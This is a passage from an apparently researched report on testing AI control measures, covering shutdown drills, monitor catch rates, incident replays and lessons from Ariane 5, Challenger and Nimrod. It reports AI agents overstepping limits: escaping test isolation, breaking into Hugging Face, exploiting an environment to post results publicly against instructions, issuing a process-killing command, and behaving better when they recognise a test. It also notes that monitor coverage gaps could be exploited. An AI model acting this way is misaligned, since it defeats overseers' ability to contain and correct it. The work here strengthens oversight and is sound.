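A law such as SB 1047 can require a developer to build an off switch, but the switch may still fail the first time someone needs it. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The company expected the training run to stop automatically, but *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that it did not and that staff had to end it by hand.

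A developer can look for such faults before an incident reveals them. Four kinds of test are useful for controllability assumptions:

| Test | What staff do | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown drill | Halt harmless copies of an agent and time the halt | Whether the halt works and how long it takes | Whether it would work on an agent that resists |
| Planted cases | Mix known examples of misbehaviour into the monitor's input and count the alerts | How often the monitor catches misbehaviour like the examples | How often it catches other kinds |
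| Replay | Run a past incident through today's monitor | Whether a known gap has closed | Whether the next incident will resemble the last |
| Continuous measurement | Compare a number from daily operations with a limit set beforehand | Whether an assumption is weakening between drills | Problems nobody has thought to measure |

### Shutdown drills

The weekly test in the coding agent's assumption record begins when security staff order a halt, so it covers only the list of copies and the halt itself. A longer drill would begin with the misbehaviour. Security staff could choose not to warn the on-call team and have a harmless agent copy a dummy file to an outside server at three on a Sunday morning. They would record when the alert went out, when someone understood it, when someone ordered a halt and when the last process ended. Those times give the left side of the timing condition.

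Software can run the short drill many times a day, but the long one wakes people up, so a developer can run it only occasionally. The result will also be too favourable if the on-call team suspects a drill, because halting a dummy agent disrupts no real work and so gives them no reason to hesitate.

Even a perfect record of drills is compatible with a fairly high failure rate. Suppose each halt has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others. The chance that *n* halts in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

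> (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The approximation is too pessimistic for very short records, so the first two rows here use the exact equation:

| Drills without a failure | Failure rate is probably under | Time needed at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 6 weeks |
| 26 | 11% | 6 months |
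| 60 | 5% | 14 months |
| 300 | 1% | 6 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 58 years |

If one drill fails, the developer needs 93 drills in total, rather than about 60, to support "under 5%".

Software could complete 3,000 short drills in five months at 20 a day. Those drills would support the claim of "under 0.1%" only for the software, because nobody can page an engineer on 3,000 nights. Claims about people will therefore have much weaker support than claims about machines, and a safety case should state them separately.

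The arithmetic also depends on the drills being independent and the system staying the same. Sixty halts on one quiet afternoon are closer to one test than to sixty, because they share the same network conditions and staff. If a developer changes its model every six weeks and each change could affect how halts work, weekly drills will never get it past the first row of the table.

On September 18, 2026, Governor Newsom signed an executive order. Stan reports that it calls for an off switch for the most capable AI models and for regular checks on that switch, so governments may soon have to decide how often to check. With one check a year, it would take 60 years without a failure to support "under 5%".

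### Planted cases

A drill with one dummy file shows only whether the monitor caught that file. To estimate how often the monitor raises an alert, the developer needs many planted cases.

Suppose the monitor catches 45 out of 50. The observed rate is 90%, but the true rate could be higher or lower, because another 50 cases of the same kind might have gone differently. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

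> (*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *r* is the observed rate, 0.9, *n* is 50, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This comes to (0.938 ± 0.092)/1.077, or roughly 79% to 96%, so the monitor could miss anywhere from about one case in 25 to about one in five. With 450 catches out of 500, the range would narrow to between 87% and 92%.

Rerunning the same test cases adds much less information than writing new ones. When Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, it got 400 results, but repeats of the same attack mostly agreed. For estimating how the monitor would do on a new attack, the effective sample size was much closer to 40 than to 400.

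The range also applies only to cases like those planted. If all 50 involve an agent copying files in bulk, the result doesn't show whether the monitor would catch an agent that spends three days gradually weakening a safety test. Length matters in particular because, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains, when a model works for hours or days, each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence has a result nobody would approve. A planted case that lasts two minutes cannot test whether the monitor would detect such a sequence.

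Staff also have to count false alarms, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch all 50 cases. Suppose the coding agent does 100,000 tasks a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. The on-call team then receives 100 false alerts a day, and a real one might wait for hours behind them. The monitor and the team together could therefore have a poor catch rate even if the monitor's own rate was excellent.

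A good catch rate also means less if the monitor doesn't cover all of the agent's work. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test six claims about its monitoring. They separate the claim that monitors cover every internal use of a model from the claim that the monitors would detect a rogue agent. If monitors cover 80% of an agent's work and catch 90% of misbehaviour there, they catch 72% overall, assuming misbehaviour is equally common in monitored and unmonitored work. An agent that knew which work was unmonitored would do worse things there.

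Another of the six claims is that the monitors can be trusted. Developers often build them from their internal models, so a flaw in training could affect both the agent and its monitor. Planted cases written by people might not reveal such a flaw, because the monitor could respond differently to another copy of the same model.

What a test shows also depends on where the planted case enters the monitoring system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers that come after the detectors inside the model: a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally people. If testers hand a planted case directly to the investigating agent, they will learn how well the agent investigates, but not whether the case would have reached it.

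Outsiders may plant cases that a developer's engineers would not think of. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week stress test that found several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring as it stood in July.

### Replaying incidents

Replaying a past incident tests a monitor on something an agent really did, whereas planted cases depend on somebody's guess about how an agent would misbehave. The simplest replay gives today's monitor the stored record. Staff can repeat this exactly, but the agent in the record can't react to any new safeguard. Alternatively, staff can rebuild the setting and let the agent run again.

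OpenAI did the second in 2026, after pausing internal access to a model trained to work for very long periods. It rebuilt a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and added its new safeguards. OpenAI gives no catch rate, but reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions and that staff judged all the misses to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access. It notes that the model might not repeat its original behaviour in a replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. When a replay produces no alert, staff therefore have to check whether the agent misbehaved at all before counting the result as a pass or a miss.

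One of the misses shows why the amount of harm done is a poor guide to how well a monitor works. The model issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end on its machine. Little harm resulted because the command timed out, which had nothing to do with the monitor. If the assumption is that the monitor catches destructive commands, this miss counts against the assumption as much as if the command had succeeded.

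Replays also favour the monitor, because engineers test it on the same incidents they studied to improve it. OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new evaluations, which it used to make the model safer. This is a sensible use of incidents, but it makes them much less useful as tests. A developer with enough incidents could withhold a few from the engineers who build the monitor and use them only for testing.

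Developers can also use known incidents to test a search of old records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while gathering material for METR, and they included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

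Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20 (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). All four also took place in tests built by the same outside firm, with the same kind of mistaken internet connection, so they are weak evidence about how well the search would find other kinds of incidents.

### Measuring against a limit

An assumption that passes a drill can fail within days. Continuous measurement can catch the change if staff measure the right thing, and safety engineers have developed two methods for choosing what to measure.

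Nancy Leveson set out the first in her 2015 paper *A Systems Approach to Risk Management through Leading Safety Indicators*. A leading indicator is a warning sign that appears before an accident. Many industries use general ones, such as a growing backlog of maintenance. Leveson instead derives them from the assumptions on which a particular system's safety depends:

1. Engineers work out how the system could cause harm and which controls prevent it.
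2. They write down what each control takes for granted.
3. For each assumption, they choose a sign that would show it weakening or failing.
4. They record how and when to check for the sign, and what to do if it appears.

These indicators closely resemble signposts, and Leveson builds on Dewar's method, including his shaping and hedging actions. The main difference is that Dewar's planners look for assumptions in a plan, while Leveson's engineers start from the ways the system could cause harm and treat operators and managers as parts of the system. Her approach is therefore more likely to identify assumptions about a developer's own competence, which Dewar's planners could overlook.

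One control on the coding agent is the launch service, which lists every copy of the agent it starts. This control relies on engineers using the service even when it is slow. The waiting time for a new copy would be a useful leading indicator, because engineers who have to wait an hour may look for another way to start one. The wait could grow for weeks before anyone ran an unlisted copy.

The second method comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, first published in 2020. Each of its safety performance indicators links a measurement and a limit to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim no longer holds, even if no accident has happened. Suppose a safety case claims that a car always passes cyclists with at least a metre to spare. If the car passes one at 60 centimetres without causing harm, the claim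 is still false and the engineers have to find out why.

Applied to the coding agent, the indicators might look like this:

| Claim | Measurement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The list contains every running copy. | Copies in the hardware records that are missing from the list, checked hourly | 0 |
| Every copy stops within ten minutes of an order. | Duration of every halt, whether a drill or real | 10 minutes, with a warning at 7 |
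| The monitor sees everything the agent does. | Share of the agent's sessions that the monitor has read | 100% |
| Staff understand an alert and decide what to do within 15 minutes. | Time from the alert to a written decision to halt or continue | 15 minutes |

Leveson's waiting time gives an early warning that a claim may become false, while the count of missing copies shows that a claim is already false.

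The last measurement ends with a written decision because acknowledging an alert is much easier than dealing with it. On September 20, OpenAI's staff acknowledged the alert in three minutes, but it took two and a half hours to stop the agent. A company that tracked only the time to acknowledgment would record that as a good result.

Limits also have to match the strength of the claim. Suppose halts succeed 95% of the time and the developer runs 26 weekly drills. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95^26, or about 74%. Under the coding agent's assumption record, any failure suspends overnight work, so the developer should expect a suspension during the trial even if halts are 95% reliable. It may well accept this, but it should do so in advance. Otherwise, after the first failure, somebody will probably argue that one bad result was to be expected and that the rule is too strict.

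### OpenAI's published figures

OpenAI has published more figures on alerts and stopping than its rivals' frameworks contain. It published the first three on August 18, 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, and the fourth on November 9 in its post on Control Room. It repeated the fourth on November 18 in its document on managing frontier risk.

| Figure | What it covers | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
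| An alert within 30 minutes | Starts when the monitoring system surfaces worrying activity | Goal |
| A pause unless staff establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false | Starts with a highest-priority alert | Rule that staff are expected to follow |
| About 20% extra computing | A share of the computing that the monitored models use to produce output | Estimate |
| Output stops within 35 seconds | Starts with a decision to stop a research job | Stated performance of the current system |

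If OpenAI used the full time allowed by all three limits, a model would stop producing output just over an hour after the monitoring system surfaced the activity. That would be too late to stop the hypothetical coding agent, which could do serious harm within 45 minutes. A typical response could be much faster, but a safety case has to allow for the slow ones.

The 35-second figure is the closest of the four to a measurement. 凤凰网 describes it as the current maximum. Because the delay comes from stored permissions, the figure looks more like a limit set by the design than a summary of timed halts. Such a limit can be better evidence than a handful of timings, since it should also hold for halts that nobody has tried yet. Someone still has to check that the software stays within the limit when thousands of jobs stop at once. Eliminating the delay is still a goal.

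The 20% is an estimate of the extra computing that monitoring needs, and OpenAI says the true figure varies substantially between workloads. If 100 chips are running monitored models, the monitors need roughly 20 more. This helps a rival company judge whether it could afford similar monitoring, but a monitor could use that much computing and still catch very little.

The times from September 20 are measurements, but of only one event. Stan reports that the alert came about 12 minutes after the agent first reached the chatbot. This is a good result, because the 12 minutes are counted from the misbehaviour itself, while OpenAI's 30-minute goal starts counting later. The whole response took about 162 minutes, almost all of it after the alert. OpenAI announced Control Room seven weeks later, so the delay doesn't show how fast the new system works. It does show that a developer should test automatic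 stops in practice, including the one OpenAI has since described for research jobs that reach the internet.

The most useful addition would be a record of drills showing how many OpenAI has run since November, at what hours, and how long the slowest took. The equivalent for the monitor would be its catch rate on planted cases, with the number of cases and a description of them.

### A model that recognises a test

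All of the arithmetic depends on the test resembling the real situation. It is invalid if a model can tell the two apart and behaves better when it thinks it is being tested.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Then only about six of sixty clean tests show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. They support a failure rate under about 39%, rather than under 5%. The developer also can't tell which six they are. It could try to estimate the share of tests the model recognises from the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

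Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, as OpenAI does when it replays past coding sessions. For the coding agent, security staff could plant files and passwords in ordinary overnight tasks instead of building a special test environment. This only reduces the problem. OpenAI accepts that evaluation conditions will never perfectly match real use, so it wants developers to combine tests with limited, monitored access and the ability to pause.

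The opposite mistake can also be dangerous, because a model that treats anything that looks artificial as a test may do real damage while believing that nothing is at stake. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude was connected to real systems.

Some tests avoid the problem. An agent's suspicions don't affect whether the hardware records match the list of copies, or whether Control Room refuses a request after staff have ordered a stop. A developer can therefore get stronger evidence for assumptions about its own machines than for assumptions about how a model is inclined to behave, which is a good reason to rely on assumptions about the machines where it can.

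### A model that does not exist yet

Safety plans often have to cover the next model as well as the current one, and nobody can run a drill on a model that hasn't been built. OpenAI's model for long tasks shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. OpenAI writes that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their isolated environments. Tests on those models would have supported the assumption that models give up when something blocks them. The new model often kept trying. In one case it spent an hour finding a weakness in its environment so that it could post its results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only on the company's internal messaging system.

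A developer can prepare for this in part by testing its defences against something stronger than the agent it plans to run. OpenAI has several of its strongest models work together to break through the isolation around its research, 日本時事新聞 reports. If a team of today's models can't get out, a slightly better single model may not manage it either. The developer can also have an old monitor watch a new agent and measure how much the catch rate falls. If last year's monitor catches 90% of the planted cases from last year's agent but only 60% from this year's, a rough estimate is that one generation of progress lowers the catch rate by 30 percentage points.

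Both methods rely on the approximate continuity that DeepMind assumes, so they would give little warning of a sudden jump. It is safer to let every test result expire when the model changes, as in the coding agent's record, and to give the new model only limited access until staff have repeated the tests.

### Whether managers would stop

A drill can reproduce almost everything about an emergency except the cost of stopping. The head of research might suspend a dummy agent within a minute, but argue for an hour about whether to stop a training run that has already used millions of dollars of computing.

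A more realistic drill would sometimes halt real work. Security staff could agree with the chief executive to stop one overnight run each quarter without telling the managers responsible for it. The loss would be small, but people would complain, and the company would learn whether its leaders defended the drill or quietly abolished it.

Past decisions are also evidence. A developer could count the highest-priority alerts that its staff failed to explain within 30 minutes, then check how often someone paused the activity. If someone did so in only three of 20 cases, the rule is not working, even if managers say they support it.

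OpenAI's managers did stop some work in the summer of 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI moved Astra to more secure environments on August 7 because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. Because most of the chips moved to other work, the managers' decision to accept a delay to their most advanced model is weak evidence about whether they would leave the chips idle if every model had to stop.

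An automatic stop avoids some of this uncertainty, because work ends unless somebody intervenes. But managers still decide when to restart and whether to keep the automatic stop on. Both decisions leave records, so a developer can check how long each stop lasted, who ended it and whether anyone had found the cause by then.

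## Whether written assumptions changed decisions in other fields

Engineers in older fields have written down hazards and assumptions for decades, and accident inquiries have examined some of those records. Three of the records failed in different ways. The designers of the Ariane 5 rocket agreed on a false assumption but recorded it where outside reviewers were unlikely to see it. NASA recorded a problem with the space shuttle's boosters as a reason not to launch, then waived it before every flight. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft listed the hazard that later destroyed one, but nobody dealt with it.

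### Ariane 5: agreed but hard to find

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 swerved off course about 30 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the official inquiry, traces the loss to two identical guidance computers running software from Ariane 4. One routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The backup computer shut down, and the active one shut down about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

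The routine did nothing useful after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets it kept running until about 40 seconds into the flight so that staff could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this, but its designers kept the routine, presumably because they saw no reason to change software that worked.

Engineers had considered the conversion. They analysed every operation that could cause such an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected because they wanted to limit the computer's workload to 80% and believed that those values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were wrong about the horizontal velocity value, and Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data.

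The project's partners had made this decision together, at several contractual levels. But the source code did not directly justify it, and the mass of documents left the assumption "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". People had already noticed and discussed the assumption, so they would not have needed a pre-mortem or a newcomer's questions to uncover it. An outside reviewer needed to be able to find it alongside the flight data that would have refuted it.

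The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the guidance system's specification, so the supplier never tested the system against it. The project originally planned to include the real guidance computers in a full flight simulation, which could have revealed the error. It dropped that plan in 1992, partly on the grounds that testing the equipment by itself should be enough to qualify it, but those tests did not cover Ariane 5's trajectory.

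Lions recommended that the project identify all the implicit assumptions in the flight software and its supporting documents about the values the software would receive, and check those assumptions against the equipment's limits. The board also wanted outsiders to take part in reviews and to examine the substance of the arguments instead of confirming that someone had done the checks.

### Challenger: a constraint that constrained nothing

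The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found written warnings going back years. In January 1978 a NASA manager signed a memo stating that proper sealing was mandatory to prevent "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The manager received no response and sent a second memo a year later, and the Commission found no reply to that one either.

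In December 1982 NASA changed the joint's classification because tests had shown that the second ring might not work as a backup. NASA's rules required such a part to survive a single failure, so the shuttle could fly only with a waiver. A senior official signed one in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Even after the change, several managers still believed that the second ring would work in all but exceptional cases, and some documents used the old classification long afterwards.

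A more serious warning came in June 1985, when engineers took apart a joint from a flight that had launched in April. The first ring had never sealed. It had eroded by 0.171 inches, although the engineers had calculated a maximum of 0.090. The second ring had held but was also damaged. In July Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. By NASA's written definition, the constraint should have stayed in force until engineers solved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

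Mulloy then waived the constraint for seven flights in a row, ending with Challenger's. After five of the six earlier flights, inspectors found erosion or signs of heat in the same type of joint. Mulloy told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the review before each launch and showing that the damage was still within NASA's experience. In practice, NASA could satisfy the constraint by discussing the problem. Each damaged ring also added to the experience against which managers judged the next one.

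The constraint did not clearly cover the joint that failed. It arose from damage to a nozzle joint, but Challenger's leak was in a field joint, which crews assemble at the launch site. According to one NASA document, the constraint applied to all O-ring problems, but the report that tracked erosion in field joints contained no similar constraint. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, argued to Mulloy that if the analysis had been wrong for one type of joint, NASA should at least have suspected that it was wrong for the other. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Thiokol, had warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order" in a memo of July 31, 1985, which made much the same point.

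NASA's rules required the booster managers to report launch constraints to the managers of the whole shuttle programme, who apparently never learned of this one. NASA headquarters did receive a briefing about the rings in August 1985, which described the lack of a good second seal in the field joint as "most critical" but concluded that flying was safe if the joints met certain conditions.

None of those conditions was a minimum temperature, although Thiokol had the data to suggest one. In its 1985 bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the joint opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The Commission lists Challenger's joint temperature as 31°F. A temperature limit would have been a much better signpost than "within our experience", because anyone could have checked it on the morning of the launch.

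NASA's routine check of the seals may have made damage to the joints more likely. Technicians tested each joint by forcing air into it, which could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas reach the rings. When they raised the test pressure for nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage to those joints rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds it reached 88%. Other things changed between flights too, but witnesses from NASA and Thiokol agreed that they had known the test could contribute to erosion. They accepted the higher pressure to be sure the rings sealed.

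### Nimrod: the hazard was on the list

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry, concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. The earliest of the design flaws responsible dated from about 1969. A safety case drawn up between 2001 and 2005 was the best opportunity to find the flaws.

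The safety case did list the danger of fire from the hot pipe, as Hazard H73. But BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. BAE deliberately did not tell its customer, the Ministry of Defence, how much work remained. The ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the company acting as independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

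Haddon-Cave blames a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to read the argument that it was. He states that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. This is plausible, since both the hot pipe and the risk of leaking fuel could have been found. But he knew which hazard to look for, while the engineers had a long list of hazards to work through.

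In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) adds that nobody at the Nimrod's home base helped write the aircraft's safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The ministry accepted the safety case during a PowerPoint session. Haddon-Cave argues that such documents had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people false confidence. Military safety cases often gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound.

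The speech also repeats the safety researcher Tim Kelly's warning about the "apologetic safety case", which is written to avoid a redesign by explaining why a known fault is acceptable. NASA's 1982 paperwork fits this description. It recorded that the second O-ring might not seal, then gave a "rationale for retention" based largely on past tests and another rocket's good record.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the ministry keep them under the name "risk cases". He meant a short account of how an organisation controls its risks, which the organisation writes itself with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The name later inspired the document that Clymer and colleagues propose for AI, but theirs is adversarial.

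The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. In a statement, Haddon-Cave singled out the creation of an independent airworthiness authority and a new structure of "duty holders". A later military regulation, *RA1205 Issue 8*, requires a valid case that an aircraft is both safe to operate "and being operated safely", so showing that the design is sound is no longer enough. The rules have improved, but a team can still comply with them mechanically, as it did with the old ones.

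### The failures that never happened

Inquiries start after something has gone wrong, so they may make written records look less useful than they are. Suppose 100 projects each record an assumption that could prove fatal. If managers act on 90 of the records and five of the other ten projects end in disaster, five inquiries will each find a written warning that managers ignored. If managers act on only ten records and five of the other 90 projects end in disaster, the inquiries will find the same thing. Studying disasters can therefore show how managers came to ignore a warning, but not how often managers ignore them.

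Averted failures leave little trace because inquiries are usually held only after something goes wrong. Lions acknowledges this in defence of Ariane's reviewers, noting that in a programme of that size "literally thousands of problems and potential failures are successfully handled" in reviews. In a small example from the report, the analysis that left three variables unprotected also led engineers to protect four others. This written analysis changed the design, and it is on public record only because the rocket blew up for a related reason. It is unknown whether any of those four protections ever prevented a failure.

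Documented uses of RAND's planning method are similarly hard to interpret. Dewar and colleagues reported in 1993 that the Army's doctrine and personnel planners had used it, and that the Army was considering it for an update of its long-range planning system. They counted this as success because planners found the method useful, but a planner can find an exercise useful and still make the same decision afterwards. The rejected assumption about Asia is stronger evidence of an effect on decisions, since planners disowned it once they saw it written down. Even so, this shows a change in their view of a document, which is much weaker evidence than a changed budget or deployment would be.

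Dewar and colleagues admit that following a single plan over time can't prove that a planning method works unless there is "a competing parallel plan". Armies and companies rarely have the resources to run one. An easier study would follow every entry that was open in an organisation's hazard lists on a given date, before anyone knew which ones mattered, for several years. Researchers could count how many led to a changed design, a delay or a cancelled operation, and how many were closed with no such effect. AI developers could start the same count with their own assumption records by noting a date and a reason whenever someone closes an entry.

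### What experiments add

Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers assign people to a method before anyone knows the result. The most relevant ones test two ways of challenging a plan's assumptions. In devil's advocacy, a person or subgroup criticises the plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, a subgroup builds a rival plan on opposing assumptions, and the two sides debate. The comparison groups either discuss the problem until they reach consensus or receive a plan from experts without organised criticism.

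*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* used a typical design. Participants read about a company and proposed strategies for it. Some received an expert's analysis, and others received a devil's advocate's critique or a dialectical debate, either in writing or on video. There was also a control group. Experiments before this one had produced conflicting results. Valacich and Schwenk later summarised the research more favourably in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, writing that both techniques had improved groups' performance compared with unchallenged expert advice.

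Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, looked for the reason. Groups that used either technique produced significantly better assumptions and recommendations than the average of their members working individually, but consensus groups did not. This is a modest result, since a group could beat its average member by listening to its best one. Still, it suggests that organised disagreement helps a group use knowledge its members already have, which is also the main argument for a pre-mortem.

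The laboratory setting limits how far these results apply. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) came closer to working life by studying fast-rising middle managers over time, but it was still a laboratory study. Participants who advise a company on paper do not have to delay a launch or tell a customer that the work is unfinished. The experiments are therefore mainly evidence about whether people state good assumptions and criticise them well. A devil's advocate might have helped Ariane's engineers, whose reasoning about one variable was faulty. At NASA, Boisjoly and the memos of 1978 and 1979 had already raised the problem, but no manager would act on it.

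Techniques for intelligence analysts, such as the key assumptions check, should be easier to evaluate than planning methods because analysts' forecasts eventually prove right or wrong. An agency could randomly assign teams to use the check or work as usual, then score both sets of forecasts. Even a clear improvement in accuracy would not show that the check changed decisions, because decision-makers may not read an accurate judgement, just as they may not read a safety case.

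The evidence on safety cases is mostly the opinion of experienced people, including both the criticism and Haddon-Cave's praise. An outcome study would compare accident rates with and without safety cases, but reforms tend to happen together. After the Nimrod review, the Ministry of Defence changed its safety cases, its regulator and its lines of responsibility at about the same time, so any later improvement could have come from one or more of these changes.

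The opinions at least agree across industries. Haddon-Cave recounts that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began reporting in 2001, heard that railway operators had outside consultants write their safety cases, mainly to satisfy regulations. One witness complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening in practice. Work on the Nimrod safety case also began in 2001 and repeated all these mistakes.

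### What separates a record that matters from one that doesn't

The accidents and experiments support some features of a good record better than others:

| Feature | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Independent critics who examine the substance | Reviewers missed the flaw in Ariane and Nimrod, and NASA's constraint did not reach the managers above the booster project. Experiments favour organised criticism. | Moderate, and the best supported of the five |
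| Help from people who do the work | Nimrod's crews and engineers had no part in the safety case. Witnesses at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry valued employees' contributions. | Moderate, but based on testimony |
| A named owner | Lions and Haddon-Cave both wanted clearer responsibility. NASA's constraint had an owner, who waived it. | Moderate as a necessary condition, poor as a sufficient one |
| A rule that stops work | The ministry could accept Nimrod's safety case with hazards still open. NASA had a rule and flew anyway. | Weak, because no case here shows such a rule stopping anything |
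| A cost to waiving the rule | Mulloy could waive his own constraint repeatedly. | Weak, because it rests on one case |

An independent evaluator has to examine the work it signs off. QinetiQ was formally independent of BAE, but its signature made the safety case look more trustworthy without adding any scrutiny. An evaluator of an AI developer could guard against this by publishing which records its staff read and which tests they watched.

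The decision-maker also has to see the record. Marshall suggests that military staffs number their assumptions and list the relevant numbers beside each decision a commander is expected to make. If NASA's senior managers had had such a list before a launch, they would at least have had to ask what the open constraint was. This proposal is untested, but it would be easy to try.

The last two features have the weakest evidence but may matter most under commercial pressure. The coding agent's assumption record requires the head of research to suspend overnight work after a failed halt. It doesn't specify who may set that requirement aside, so in a busy week the head of research might do so. Another entry could deal with this:

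> Only the chief executive and the head of security, acting together, can waive the conditions for resuming overnight work. They write down their reason and send it to the outside evaluator the same day. The waiver lasts seven days, and they cannot renew it for the same reason.

Under a similar rule, Mulloy would have needed another person's agreement to waive the constraint for the first flight and a new reason for each of the next six. But Mulloy had helped impose the constraint, and a manager who knew it would be hard to waive might never have imposed it. The power to declare that an assumption has failed should therefore go to someone who doesn't have to meet the launch date.

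## What AI companies did when an assumption failed or a threshold was reached

AI companies faced decisions like NASA's several times in 2026. Staff at OpenAI had to decide whether to stop a test after a warning, and its leaders had to decide what to do about a model that might have crossed a danger threshold they had set in advance. Anthropic had to decide whether to keep testing its models on the live internet. A rule written beforehand, the incident itself, or outside pressure could have influenced each decision, and the published accounts give some evidence of which did.

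### Three alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI received an alert about agents in a hacking test two weeks before its agents in the same test broke into Hugging Face. The table follows the alerts and decisions that OpenAI described in its technical report. The assumptions in the last column are inferred from what staff did, because OpenAI did not state them.

| Date in 2026 | What staff knew and did | Assumption that failed |
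|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to a hacking test and found that agents were passing messages through a shared software service. They advised that the test need not stop. | Odd behaviour in a hacking test is part of the test and will stay inside it. |
| July 5 | The shared service had crashed. Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, and by the next day staff had rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they knew of. | Closing the known weaknesses will contain the agents. |
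| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed. | The test environment is isolated again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's account mentions no alert at the time. | Someone will notice if agents leave the test environment. |
| July 17–20 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. After a new alert on July 19, staff found evidence on July 20 that OpenAI's own agents were involved. | If OpenAI's agents attack another company, OpenAI will know. |
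| July 23–29 | OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the model family responsible. On July 29 they found one more version. | The list of running copies is complete. |

The June 27 advice was less careless than it looks now. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software weaknesses, so a network scan by one of its agents could look like ordinary work. The responders apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service the day before. OpenAI has not said how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

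But the responders did know that agents were exchanging messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents in these tests were meant to be isolated from one another, so an assumption behind the test had failed. Suppose OpenAI had written beforehand, "Agents in separate runs cannot exchange messages. If they do, the run stops until someone has found out how." The on-call staff would then have needed to know only whether agents were exchanging messages, which they already knew. Without such a rule, they had to judge how dangerous the messages were.

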